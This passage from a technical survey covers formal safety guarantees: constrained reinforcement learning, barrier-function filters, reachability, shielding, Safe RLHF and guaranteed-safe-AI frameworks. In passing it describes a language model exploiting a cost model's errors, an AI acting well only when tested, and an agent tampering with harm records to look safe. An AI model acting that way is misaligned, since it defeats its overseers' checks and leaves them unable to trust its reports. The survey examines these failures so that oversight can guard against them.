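Here *sₜ* and *aₜ* are the state and action at step *t*. Recent work such as *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses this definition of an acceptable policy.

Suppose an injury costs 1, everything else costs 0, and *d* = 0.01. A policy then complies even if it injures someone in one episode in a hundred. At that rate, if the robot makes 200 deliveries a day, the hospital should expect two injuries a day.

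Some versions permit more than that because they give later costs less weight. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) multiplies the cost at step *t* by γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor that is usually below 1. With γ = 0.99, an injury at step 200 counts as 0.134. A policy that injures someone at that step in 7% of episodes has an expected cost of 0.0094, which is within the limit. Discounting makes the mathematics easier, but it is hard to justify when the injuries are only minutes apart.

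Many learning algorithms replace the constraint with a penalty weighted by λ. They maximise reward minus λ times cost, raising λ while the expected cost is above the limit and lowering it otherwise. A robot that learns this way on a real ward can hurt people before λ settles, even if its final policy satisfies the constraint.

### On average, with high probability, or at every step

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven ways to write the safety constraint. The choice affects which policies count as safe. For example, hypothetical policy A enters a forbidden area in 1% of episodes and stays for ten steps, while policy B enters it in 10% of episodes and leaves after one step. Both spend an average of 0.1 steps per episode in the area, so a limit on expected time there treats them the same, but a limit on the probability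 of entering can allow A and rule out B.

- Both policies spend 0.1 steps per episode in the area on average, so a limit on the average treats them alike.
- A chance constraint limits the probability of ever entering the area. If the limit is 5%, A passes and B fails.
- A constraint that must hold with probability 1 at every step rules out both.

A constraint that applies at every step is not necessarily strict. One of the seven forms only requires the expected cost at each step to stay below a limit. If an injury has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.01, the chance of at least one injury in an episode of 100 independent steps can reach 63%.

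The probability of ever entering the area is at most the expected number of steps there, so limiting the expected number to 0.05 also limits the probability to 0.05. Chance constraints are hard to solve directly, and Wachi and colleagues describe work that limits the expected number instead. Any policy that meets this limit also meets the chance constraint, but the limit is sometimes too strict. It would rule out policy A, which averages 0.1 steps in the area, although A easily meets the 5% chance constraint.

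By the 3/*n* rule, no number of trials without a failure can establish that the probability of failure is zero. A guarantee that holds at every step requires knowing what can happen next, and for machines that move, much of that knowledge comes from physics.

### Invariant sets and barrier functions

A set of states is forward invariant if every run that starts in it stays in it. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, describe such a set with a function *h* of the state *x*, where the safe states are those with *h*(*x*) ≥ 0. The function is a control barrier function if, in every safe state, the machine has some available action *u* for which

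*dh*/*dt* ≥ −*k h*(*x*)

with *k* a positive constant. (In the general definition, any continuous, strictly increasing function of *h* that is zero at zero can replace *k h*.) Far inside the safe set, *h* may fall quickly. Near the edge it may fall only slowly, and at the edge it may not fall at all. If the machine always takes an action that meets the condition, *h* is at least *h*(0)e^(−*kt*) at time *t*, which never drops below zero.

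A safety filter applies the condition to a controller that somebody designed for another purpose, such as keeping to a timetable. At each moment the filter takes the controller's proposed action and solves

minimise ‖*u* − *u*ₙₒₘ‖² subject to *dh*/*dt* ≥ −*k h*(*x*)

where *u*ₙₒₘ is the proposed action, as *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) formulates it. If the proposal meets the condition, it goes through unchanged. Otherwise the filter substitutes the closest action that does. The problem is small enough to solve in real time: Ames and colleagues report that similar controllers have run 200 to 1,000 times a second on a walking robot and on scale cars.

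Take a car that approaches a fixed obstacle. Let *d* now stand for the distance to the obstacle, *v* for the speed, and *b* for the strongest braking the car can manage. The car needs *v*²/(2*b*) metres to stop, so a natural choice is

*h* = *d* − *v*²/(2*b*)

With *v* = 20 m/s and *b* = 5 m/s², the stopping distance is 400/10 = 40 m. If the car brakes at a rate *a*, the distance shrinks at rate *v* and the speed falls at rate *a*, so *dh*/*dt* = *v*(*a*/*b* − 1). The condition becomes *a* ≥ *b*(1 − *kh*/*v*). The table shows the result for *k* = 0.5 per second and *v* = 20 m/s.

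| Distance to obstacle | *h* | Weakest braking that the filter accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 60 m | −2.5 m/s² (the car may even accelerate) |
| 80 m | 40 m | 0 |
| 60 m | 20 m | 2.5 m/s² |
| 40 m | 0 | 5 m/s² |

Because *h* accounts for the braking limit *b*, the required braking never exceeds *b* as long as *h* is not negative, so a permitted action always exists. In a simulation of cruise control, Ames and colleagues first used a barrier that ignored such limits. The car kept its distance but exceeded the usual comfort limits on acceleration. Their barrier for keeping a car in its lane has the same form as the barrier above, with distance to the edge of the lane in place of *d* and sideways speed in place of *v*.

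### When the model is wrong

Now suppose the road is wet and the car can brake at only 3 m/s². It needs 400/6, or about 67 m, to stop from 20 m/s. The filter still uses *b* = 5, and it intervenes later when *k* is larger. With a very large *k*, the car may keep travelling at almost 20 m/s until the obstacle is about 40 m away. Braking at 3 m/s² from there reduces *v*² from 400 to 400 − 2 × 3 × 40 = 160, so the car hits the obstacle at 12.6 m/s, about 45 km/h. With *k* = 0.5, the filter requires braking from 80 m onwards, but a car that brakes no harder than required still hits the obstacle at about 5 m/s.

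The guarantee does not apply, because the car cannot brake at 5 m/s². Checking *h* during the drive does not help, because the car is already too close to stop by the time the computed value falls to zero. At 20 m/s, it would need 27 m more than it has left.

A designer can assume the worse value from the start. The filter then keeps a car travelling at 20 m/s at least 67 m from the obstacle, even on dry roads, where 40 m would be enough. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) shows more generally that, under disturbances the model leaves out, a somewhat larger set stays invariant instead of the intended one. Placing the boundary a few metres in front of the obstacle therefore protects against small errors, but the wet road would require a margin of 27 m at 20 m/s.

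A filter can also fail with a perfect model if the conditions it must satisfy conflict. One barrier may require hard braking while another, or the limits of the actuators, rules it out. The optimisation problem then has no solution, so the filter has no action to return. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, derive tests that a designer can run in advance to find the states in which a permitted action exists. The tests only cover systems with linear equations, which excludes many robots.

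### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

For the car, *h* follows from school physics. For most machines nobody can write *h* down, but Hamilton–Jacobi reachability can compute it. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) presents the problem as a game between two players. One player controls the machine and tries to keep it out of an unsafe set. The other controls the disturbance, such as wind or another pilot, and tries to force the machine in. The second player can react instantly to each of the first player's moves, so the result covers the worst case.

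The calculation starts from a function *l* that is negative or zero exactly in the unsafe set, for example the distance between two aircraft minus the required separation. The value of a state is the lowest *l* that the machine will reach within the time horizon if the controller and the disturbance both play optimally. Where the value is positive, the controller can keep the machine safe whatever the disturbance does. The other states form the backward reachable tube, from which the disturbance can force a violation. The calculation also gives the controller's best action in each state.

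The wet road can be modeled this way by letting the disturbance set the available braking anywhere between 3 and 5 m/s². The worst case is 3 m/s², so the safe states are those with *d* greater than *v*²/6. This guarantee holds on wet and dry roads, but not on ice, where the car cannot brake even at 3 m/s².

The standard method computes the value at every point of a grid. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems* (2026) explains that a grid with *M* points for each of *n* dimensions has *Mⁿ* points. The result is still an approximation, because an exact one would need an infinitely fine grid. Modeling two aircraft at fixed speeds and the same height takes three dimensions, two for their relative position and one for the difference in heading, so a grid with 100 points per dimension has a million points. At the same resolution, five dimensions need 10 billion points, and a common twelve-dimensional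 model of a drone needs 10²⁴. Grids become impractical beyond about five dimensions, according to *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022).

Neural networks can replace the grid. In *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026) report accurate value functions on test problems with up to 80 dimensions, and a small racing car that works from more than 16,000 input values. But a learned function has errors, and if its value is wrongly positive in a dangerous state, the controller will enter that state. *ConDR* (2026) trains the network so that its errors tend to enlarge the unsafe set, which restricts movement somewhat but does not reduce safety. This training does not prove that the controller is safe, and the known ways to bound the remaining error enlarge the unsafe set everywhere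 by the size of the worst error found.

### Shielding

Some rules are easier to write in temporal logic than as a function of position and speed. Shielding turns such a rule into a filter on the actions of a learning system. Suppose a hospital robot must never be in a doorway together with a person:

**G** ¬(*robot in doorway* ∧ *person in doorway*)

where ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". The robot needs two steps to pass through the doorway, and a person can walk one cell per step. The designer builds the shield as follows:

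1. Software translates the rule into a finite automaton, as with the payment rule for the shop's agent.
2. It combines the automaton with a finite model of every move that the robot and the people can make.
3. It marks all states that violate the rule. Then it marks every state from which the people's moves can lead to a marked state whatever the robot does, and repeats this until nothing changes.
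4. In use, the shield removes any action that could lead to a marked state. The learner chooses among the rest.

If a person is two cells away when the robot enters the doorway, the doorway is otherwise empty, so a monitor that detects violations only once they occur would allow the robot to enter. Two steps later, the person can be in the doorway with the robot. The shield therefore allows entry only if everyone is at least three cells away. A shield's test is stricter than Agent-C's because the robot must be able to keep following the rule whatever the people around it do, while Agent-C requires only that some continuation satisfies the rule.

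The guarantee depends on the model of those people, since someone who runs at two cells per step can reach the doorway from four cells away. Late information causes a similar problem, because if the robot's view of the corridor is one step old, a person who seems three cells away may be only two away. Cano Córdoba extends shields to delayed observations by having them allow for every state the surroundings may have reached in the meantime, and tests them in a driving simulator.

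The number of states is again a limit. One robot and three people on a ward divided into 100 cells have 100⁴, or 100 million, possible combinations of positions. The rule also does not require the robot to make progress, so the robot may wait outside the doorway all morning if the corridor is busy.

| Method | What it promises | Model it requires | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained Markov decision process | Expected cost within a limit | Simulator or data from which to estimate the cost | Large neural networks, including language models |
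| Control barrier function | The state never leaves the set *h* ≥ 0 | Equations of motion, limits on actions, and a suitable *h* | Runs hundreds of times a second once someone has found *h* |
| Reachability on a grid | No unsafe state within the time horizon, against the worst disturbance | Equations of motion and bounds on the disturbance | About five dimensions |
| Learned reachability | The same, if the learned function is accurate enough | The same | Up to 80 dimensions in tests |
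| Shielding | The rule holds in every run | Finite model of all possible moves | Limited by the number of states |

### A small verified module on a large model

Robots increasingly run on large pretrained models that take in camera images and spoken or written instructions. Nobody can write equations for such a model's choices, and the model is too large for current verifiers. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) therefore splits the robot's policy into two parts, in a design called FEARL. A large controller interprets the image and the instruction and outputs a short list of numbers between −1 and 1. A safety module with only two layers of 32 neurons takes these numbers and the readings of a few safety sensors, and chooses the action.

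The verifier analyses only the small module. An indoor robot, for example, uses eleven laser beams to measure distances across the half of its surroundings in front of it. A typical property is that the robot does not drive forward when the beams ahead detect an obstacle within 20 cm. This property must hold for every list of numbers that the controller could send, so a misread image or instruction cannot make the module break the rule.

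Verification separates the input regions where the module satisfies the rules from those where it may violate them. In the latter regions, a shield checks each action and replaces unsafe ones. Corsi and colleagues tested the design in simulation over 100 episodes per policy. SmolVLA, in the third row, is an existing vision-language-action model, trained to turn images and instructions into robot movements.

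| Task | Inputs certified | Success without shield | Success with shield | Violations without shield | Violations with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple 2D arena | 99.4% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Indoor robot, custom controller | 78.9% | 73.1% | 71.3% | 1.3% | 0% |
| Indoor robot, SmolVLA | 91.2% | 80.1% | 68.2% | 2.7% | 0% |
| Outdoor robot | 82.7% | 89.6% | 87.2% | 1.6% | 0% |

The paper describes the loss of performance as small, which is true for three of the tasks. But with SmolVLA, the success rate fell by 12 percentage points even though the shield replaced only 1.13% of actions.

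The certificate is statistical and is meant to ensure, with 99.99% confidence, that at most 0.5% of the certified inputs are unsafe. This is weaker than the proofs of tools such as α,β-CROWN. The 0.5% also counts all inputs equally, while a robot encounters some far more often than others. The paper's theorem corrects for this by multiplying 0.5% by the share of inputs that are certified (0.789) and by the highest density with which the robot visits any input. This density is 1 if the robot visits all inputs equally often. It is at least 1,000 if the visits are confined to a thousandth of the input space, which is plausible with eleven beams. The bound on the violation rate is then at least 0.005 × 0.789 × 1,000, or almost 400%, which gives no guarantee because a rate can't exceed 100% anyway.

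The team also ran a version of the indoor policy on a physical Hello Robot Stretch 2 in an area of about 2.5 by 1.8 metres. Over 18 episodes with the shield, the robot reached its goal in 61.1% and never collided. Without the shield, it reached the goal equally often but collided in 27.8% of episodes, which corresponds to 5 in 18. If both runs had 18 episodes, chance alone would produce a difference this large, in either direction, about 5% of the time. The shield probably helped, but by the same reasoning as the 3/*n* rule, the true collision rate with the shield could still be as high as 15%.

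The printed rules forbid driving forward only when two or three particular neighbouring beams all report an obstacle, so a chair leg that meets only the middle beam appears to trigger none of the rules. If a beam returns no valid reading, the software on the physical robot records the maximum distance of three metres, so a glass door that reflects nothing back would count as open space. The module could then drive into the door without violating its specification.

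The rules can also conflict. They forbid turning left or driving forward when an obstacle is close on the left, and turning right or driving forward when one is close on the right. In a narrow gap, they forbid all three of the robot's actions, and it has no "stop" action. Adding one would easily fix the problem here, but stopping is not always safe or possible for an aircraft or a car on a motorway.

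Corsi and colleagues acknowledge that the method covers only what the safety sensors can measure. Their example is a rule against putting a glass cup near the edge of a table. To apply it, the robot has to recognise the cup, and it does that with the large, unverified controller.

### From robots to language models

Language models have no equations of motion, so researchers have mainly used the constrained Markov decision process for them. This work starts from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences as a score, and the language model learns to write answers that score highly. In the decision process, the user's prompt is the state and the language model's answer is the action.

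If a single score covers both helpfulness and harmlessness, a very helpful answer can score well despite being harmful. *Safe RLHF*, by Josef Dai and colleagues at Peking University (2023), scores the two separately. People judged helpfulness and harmfulness independently, and the team trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model on the harmfulness judgements. The cost is positive for harmful answers and negative for harmless ones. Training maximises the language model's expected reward while keeping its expected cost below a limit, and a multiplier λ balances the two. After three rounds on a model with 7 billion parameters, the share of harmful answers in the team's evaluation fell from 53.08% to 2.45%.

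Dai and colleagues first applied the cost constraint to every answer, then applied it only to the average cost because reinforcement learning could not ensure the stricter form. Since costs can be negative, harmless answers can offset harmful ones. Suppose a refusal scores −2 and a dangerous answer scores +8. A model that refuses four of five requests and answers the fifth dangerously has an average cost of 0, which meets a limit of zero.

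Xiyue Peng and colleagues called this problem "safety compensation" in their 2024 paper on Rectified Policy Optimization. Their method penalises every prompt whose cost is too high, so excessive caution on one prompt cannot offset danger on another. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extended the original approach to models that also take images. The 2025 paper on high-confidence constraints applies the Seldonian safety test to language models. Its method trains a model under a deliberately pessimistic version of the cost limit to make it more likely to pass the test. The experiments used three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters.

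All these methods limit a learned score, which predicts how people would judge an answer. The prediction can be accurate on average and still fail once another model is trained against it. Suppose that, for some prompt, a language model could give 1,000 different answers, 50 of them harmful, and the cost model wrongly scores 2 of the 50 as harmless. If the language model picks answers at random, only 0.2% of its answers are harmful ones that the cost model misses. Training pushes it towards the most helpful answer with an acceptable score. If that is one of the two misjudged answers, the language model will learn to give it nearly every time. An error rate measured before training therefore does not limit the error rate afterwards. Collecting new human judgements on the trained model's own answers, as Dai and colleagues did between rounds, catches some of these errors, but the model can learn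 to give other misjudged answers in the next round.

A barrier function for a car has a similar weakness if a sensor is wrong, but an engineer can check the sensor against a tape measure. No comparable instrument exists for harm from an answer, and the people who judge answers see only the text, not what a reader later does with it. For example, the correct adult dose of a painkiller is harmless if an adult takes it but dangerous if a parent gives it to a small child. If the parent never mentions the child, the cost model receives the same text in both cases.

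## Can a guarantee be given for general-purpose AI?

A guarantee that covers what a reader does with an answer, as in the painkiller example, needs a model of how answers affect the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed such models for AI systems in general, including future systems more intelligent than people.

Some researchers argue that testing alone cannot give enough assurance for general-purpose AI. ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, but users found ways round its safeguards within a day of its release. A capable system might also recognise a test and behave well only during it.

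### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues define a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee that comes from three components. The world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, the specification states which effects are acceptable, and the verifier checks the system against the specification, relative to the world model. Their Definition 3.1 adds three conditions:

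- The specification encodes the risks that society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation.
- The verifier gives a proof, a bound on the probability of failure, or a comparable assurance, such as an estimate that converges on the right value with more computation.
- The world model covers every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, errs on the side of caution.

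An appendix gives a formal version. A policy π chooses actions based on past observations and actions. A world model *m* takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. It returns a set because designers may not know the probabilities, which is called Knightian uncertainty. The specification φ gives each pair of policy and world model a value between 0 and 1, such as the probability that someone dies within a year. The verifier *V* computes or estimates this value, and the system qualifies if *V*(π, *m*) lies in a permitted range, for example below 0.0001.

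This formal version leaves out the first and third conditions. It does not require *m* to resemble the world or φ to reflect anyone's deliberation, so a system with a badly wrong world model can satisfy it. Showing that either condition holds requires evidence that no verifier can produce.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways to build each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

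| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Judgements of a pool of people | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people wrote | Ordinary language, which a black-box AI interprets | Standard set of tests |
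| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Tests with randomised details |
| 4 | Models proved consistent with the laws of physics | Logical formula with learned components for some concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failures |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts that AI writes and people audit | The same search, using the system's internal states |
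| 6 | – | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | Method that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | – | Everything people might want, in all contexts | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | – | – | Level 7 with a known limit on what remains unchecked |
| 9 | – | – | Sound upper bound on the probability of failure, including proofs that it is zero |
| 10 | – | – | Level 9 with a proof short enough for people to check |

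"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" considers only verifier levels 8 to 10 strong enough. A chatbot whose developer trains it on human ratings and then tests it for harmful answers would have no explicit world model, a specification at level 1 or 2, and a verifier no higher than level 5.

The top level for world models is hard to meet because the specification cannot depend on facts that differ between worlds. A program can satisfy "never send the password" in every world, but it cannot satisfy "never hurt anyone" in every world unless it does almost nothing.

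The paper sketches a definition of harm based on causal models, which describe how outcomes would change if some event had been different. Each outcome gets a utility between 0 and 1, and each situation has a default utility that people would normally expect. An event causes harm if the outcome is worse than the default and an alternative event would have led to a better outcome. Suppose the default for a patient is 0.8, the right dose gives 0.9, and no drug gives 0.4. The program that always recommends zero then harms the patient, although it satisfied the original upper limit on doses. With a default of 0.3, the same recommendation would not count as harm, so whoever sets the default largely decides what counts as harm.

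### From a DNA order to a guarantee

The paper sketches eight applications, from translating computer code to stabilising the climate. One concerns companies that make DNA to order, whose customers might request a sequence that helps to produce a pathogen.

1. The specification requires the company to reject sequences usable for pathogens or toxins, and to accept those that benefit human health.
2. The world model describes how molecular structures relate to disease.
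3. The AI system is a "bioengineering agent" that checks whether the risk from each sequence stays below a conservative bound.

None of the eight sketches lists a separate verifier. This one comes closest because the agent does the checking itself, but a separate program would still have to check the agent's calculation. Otherwise, a mistake by the agent would directly affect the decision.

Suppose the bound is a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious harm. For one order, three world models give risks of 1 in a billion, 1 in 100 million and 2 in 100,000. If the company trusts the models equally, the average risk is about 0.7 in 100,000, and it accepts the order. If it cannot say how far to trust each model, it must use the highest figure and reject the order. Even then, the guarantee covers only the effects in the model. A customer could order two harmless pieces from different companies and join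 them into something harmful. To meet the third condition in the definition, the world model would have to include other companies' orders and the customer's laboratory.

### People inside the world model

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and easy to interpret. They suggest listing the things a person might do, without assigning probabilities, and requiring the verifier to check every one.

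This works for the dosing program if the list is short. Suppose the nurse may type the weight in kilograms or pounds, and the specification limits the dose to 5 mg per kilogram of true weight *w*. The number in pounds is about 2.2 times the number in kilograms, so below the 400 mg cap the dose is 11*wk*, which exceeds 5*w* whenever *k* is above 0.45. The verifier therefore reports a violation without needing an estimate of how often nurses make this mistake.

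A longer list can make the result useless. If the nurse may type any weight, the true weight could always be 2 kg, so the program can never safely recommend more than 10 mg. A 70 kg adult with normal kidneys, who needs 350 mg, would then get at most 10 mg.

Uncertainty about the model also weakens a guarantee over time. If a model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof that covers *n* steps gives a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ that the specification holds in reality. With ε = 0.001 and one step a minute, this bound falls to 24% after a day. A 99% guarantee for the day requires ε to be at most about 7 in a million. By the 3/*n* rule, establishing this with 95% confidence would take about 430,000 correct predictions in a row, in conditions that match future use. At one prediction a minute, that would take about ten months.

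The paper therefore recommends monitoring the world model's predictions and handing control to a simpler backup system if they turn out wrong. It also recommends authorising a system for a limited time and verifying it again before renewal. These measures help most when harm develops slowly enough for the monitor to detect the error first.

### A bound from many possible world models

Nobody may be able to write down one correct world model for a general-purpose system. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, start from a large collection of candidate models, which they call theories. Each theory τ has a prior probability, assigned before any data arrive. After data *D*, its posterior probability is proportional to the prior times the probability that τ gave to the data:

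P(τ | *D*) ∝ P(τ) P(*D* | τ)

Suppose four theories remain, and an agent proposes an action.

| Theory | Posterior probability | Probability of harm if the theory is true |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.1% |
| B | 30% | 1% |
| C | 8% | 20% |
| D | 2% | 90% |

The average probability of harm, weighted by the posteriors, is 3.8%. A guardrail that blocks actions above 5% would allow this one, but if C is true, the real risk is 20%.

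Bengio and colleagues instead bound the risk of an action using the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible. They rank the theories from highest to lowest posterior probability and keep each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and those ranked above it. The bound is the highest probability of harm under any of the theories kept. They prove that if α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the bound is at least as high as the true risk for every action at all times.

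In the example, suppose each of the four theories has a prior of 25%. With α = 0.04, the rule keeps A, B and C, so the bound is 20%, and the guarantee holds with probability 80%. Raising that probability to 95% requires α below 0.0125. At α = 0.01, the rule also keeps D, which raises the bound to 90%.

The proof uses the fact that, when the data come from the true theory, the inverse of that theory's posterior never rises on average. The chance that the posterior ever falls below δ times the theory's prior is therefore at most δ. Bengio and colleagues compare this to a share whose price is not expected to rise, and which therefore has at most a 10% chance of ever growing tenfold. If the posterior never falls that low, it stays above α. The combined posterior in the rule is never more than 1, so the rule keeps the true theory. The highest probability of harm among the theories kept is then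 at least the true probability.

Unlike the guarantees from conformal risk control, this result does not assume that future data resemble past data. It assumes that the true theory is among the candidates, that its prior is above zero, and that the candidates can be listed one by one. It also assumes exact posteriors, which are usually impossible to compute for large collections of candidates.

A general-purpose system needs to consider a wide range of theories, which makes the rule more cautious. With a million equally likely theories, a 95% guarantee requires α below 0.00000005. A theory with a posterior probability of one in ten million could then block an action.

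The paper also proves a simpler result for independent data from a fixed distribution. After enough observations, the theory with the highest product of posterior and harm probability gives an upper bound on the true risk. But the theorem does not give the number of observations needed, so a user cannot tell from it when the bound becomes valid.

Bengio and colleagues tested both rules on a simulated game in which an agent chooses among ten options with unknown rewards. A reward above a threshold causes an explosion that ends the game, and there are 1,024 theories about the rewards. They ran 10,000 games per setting. With α close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With intermediate values, the results resembled simple averaging. With large values, the rule usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50% chance of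 an explosion. A 95% guarantee in this game would require α below about 0.00005, which is at the cautious end of the range.

The risks add up over a game, as they do with a limit on the expected cost at each step. If each action has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of an explosion within 25 steps is 93%, even if the guardrail estimates every risk exactly.

The data may also fail to distinguish harm from a record of harm. Suppose one theory predicts when patients are harmed and another predicts when the hospital records harm. Both fit equally well as long as the records are accurate. If the records later become incomplete, the data favour the second theory, and an agent that hides harm may look safe. The rule keeps both theories while the records are accurate, provided α is small enough. If the true theory treats tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail can block the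 first attempt to tamper with them.

One of the paper's co-authors agreed, in a 2024 post also titled *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, that the hard part is obtaining the oracle, a system that supplies these posteriors and harm probabilities. The co-author described the ambition as "a safety case involving proofs", meaning an overall argument for safety that includes some proofs. If a neural network estimates the probabilities, the agent may also learn which dangerous actions the network wrongly rates as safe, as in the example of the language model trained against a cost model.

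### Dickson's objections and the replies

In 2024 Andrew Dickson criticized the hope that formal verification could protect people from advanced AI. Steve Omohundro, who had worked on the framework with Dalrymple and colleagues, replied.

Dickson first objects that nobody has an adequate model of the physical and human world. Physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of formal rules, so he expects guarantees to cover, at best, rough approximations over short periods. Omohundro answered that physicists know the fundamental laws behind everyday events, and that engineers already work with reliable approximations. People rely on millions of bridges because their designers followed tested rules, and software could prove that an AI's bridge design follows the same rules.

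He also pointed out that a proof need not predict every detail. A mass *M* on a spring with stiffness *k* obeys *Ma* = −*kx*, where *x* is its displacement and *a* its acceleration. Its energy is *E* = ½*Mv*² + ½*kx*², where *v* is its velocity. This energy is constant because its rate of change is *v*(*Ma* + *kx*) = 0, so the displacement never exceeds √(2*E*/*k*).

The spring example shows that some long-term guarantees are possible, but it relies on a conserved quantity, and nobody knows of a similar one for a disease or an argument between two people. The bridges are weaker evidence than they seem, because engineers improved their rules after many failures. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. Unlike a bridge, an AI system under strong pressure to achieve a goal may also find gaps that its designers left in the specification.

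Dalrymple and colleagues answer the same objection by arguing that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This inference seems hasty, because causing a disaster only requires predicting the results of one plan that works, while proving safety requires a model that is right about every plan the system might choose. The dangerous system's own model may also be encoded in billions of parameters that nobody can interpret.

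They also say that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage because a regulator can challenge a written assumption, though writing it down doesn't make it any more likely to be true.

Dickson's second objection is that a model also needs data on initial conditions. Someone who knew every law of chemistry would still need facts about human cells to predict whether a molecule is toxic. The 2024 paper concedes this in a footnote and proposes to infer the missing facts from observations while allowing for uncertainty. The objection therefore defeats a claim of absolute proof about toxicity, but a statistical guarantee remains possible, within the limits set by sample size and distribution shift.

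The third objection is that a proof about a design does not carry over to the object in use. A chip with a verified design can still have a manufacturing fault, or someone can replace it. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through the hardware. They propose building systems from simple components, each with its own proof, and adding sensors that detect tampering and erase secret keys. These measures would make an attack harder, but someone would still have to establish that the factory built the sensors as designed.

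A related difficulty arises even in pure software. An AI agent might send a series of ordinary requests that triggers an unknown bug in someone else's database. Proving that it never will would require a model of every program it might reach, including the bugs. Omohundro's approach is to prove instead that the database withstands any request, whoever sends it. That requires a model of only one program, which engineers can design to be easy to verify. This approach protects the database from a hostile AI without any proof about the AI, but it doesn't protect systems that haven't been secured in this way.

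### What no verifier can do

Some limits hold however powerful computers become. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice published a proof that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property. The only exceptions are trivial properties, which either all programs have or none do.

For example, no checker can always decide whether a program ever sends a forbidden command. If one could, it could also decide whether any program *Q* that cannot send commands itself finishes. It would only need to check a new program that runs *Q* and then sends the forbidden command, because the new program sends that command exactly when *Q* finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no checker can decide this for every such *Q*.

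The theorem rules out only a single method that works for all programs. Engineers can still prove that a particular program is safe, or design programs so that they can be verified. For example, they can put any program inside a wrapper that passes on only commands from an approved list, so no forbidden command is sent even if nobody can tell what the program inside would do. Agent-C and the small safety module on the robot use this design.

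The theorem also does not apply to a neural network with fixed parameters if it has finitely many possible inputs and each run is sure to end, because a program could in principle check every input. In practice, a language model has too many inputs to check this way. With 100,000 possible tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens. Current verifiers do not need to check inputs one by one, but so far they work only for much smaller networks and simpler properties.

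Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, claims a limit even for checking individual cases. The Kolmogorov complexity *K*(*x*) of a string of digits *x* is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity, while a million coin flips almost certainly have high complexity. Hasan encodes an input, the system's output and the policy it should follow as a single string. His theorem states that, for any fixed sound proof system and all sufficiently large *n*, the system cannot prove any statement of the form

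"*x* complies with the policy, and *K*(*x*) > *n*".

The proof adapts an argument that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. Suppose the system could prove a statement of the form *K*(*x*) > *n* for some very large *n*. A short program could then search through all proofs for the first one of this form and print its *x*. That program would be a short description of *x*, so *K*(*x*) could not exceed *n*, and the system would have proved a false statement.

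Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases above any given level of complexity, but this does not follow for policies that a program can check. The verifier needs to prove only that a case complies, not that it is complex. For example, a policy might limit only the dose in dosing records that contain long, irregular notes. However complex the records are, a program can certify every compliant one by reading the dose and comparing it with the limit.

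The conclusion does hold for some harder policies, such as "this program never sends a forbidden command", because no sound verifier can prove every true statement of that kind. But this follows from the undecidability behind Rice's theorem and doesn't require an argument about complexity.

Hasan recommends that systems attach a proof to each output. This is sensible engineering, since checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. But the theoretical limit remains, because no one can attach a proof that a case complies when none exists in the verifier's logic.

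### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK public funder, has put £59 million into a programme based on these ideas. David Dalrymple was the programme's first director, and Nora Ammann, another co-author of the 2024 paper, has succeeded him. The programme originally aimed to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies the AI's outputs before they take effect.

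Nine teams began work in April 2025 on applications in fields such as infrastructure, healthcare and manufacturing, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One Oxford team planned to coordinate electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on the British power grid. Grid operators had not adopted the learning method the team uses because it lacked safety guarantees.

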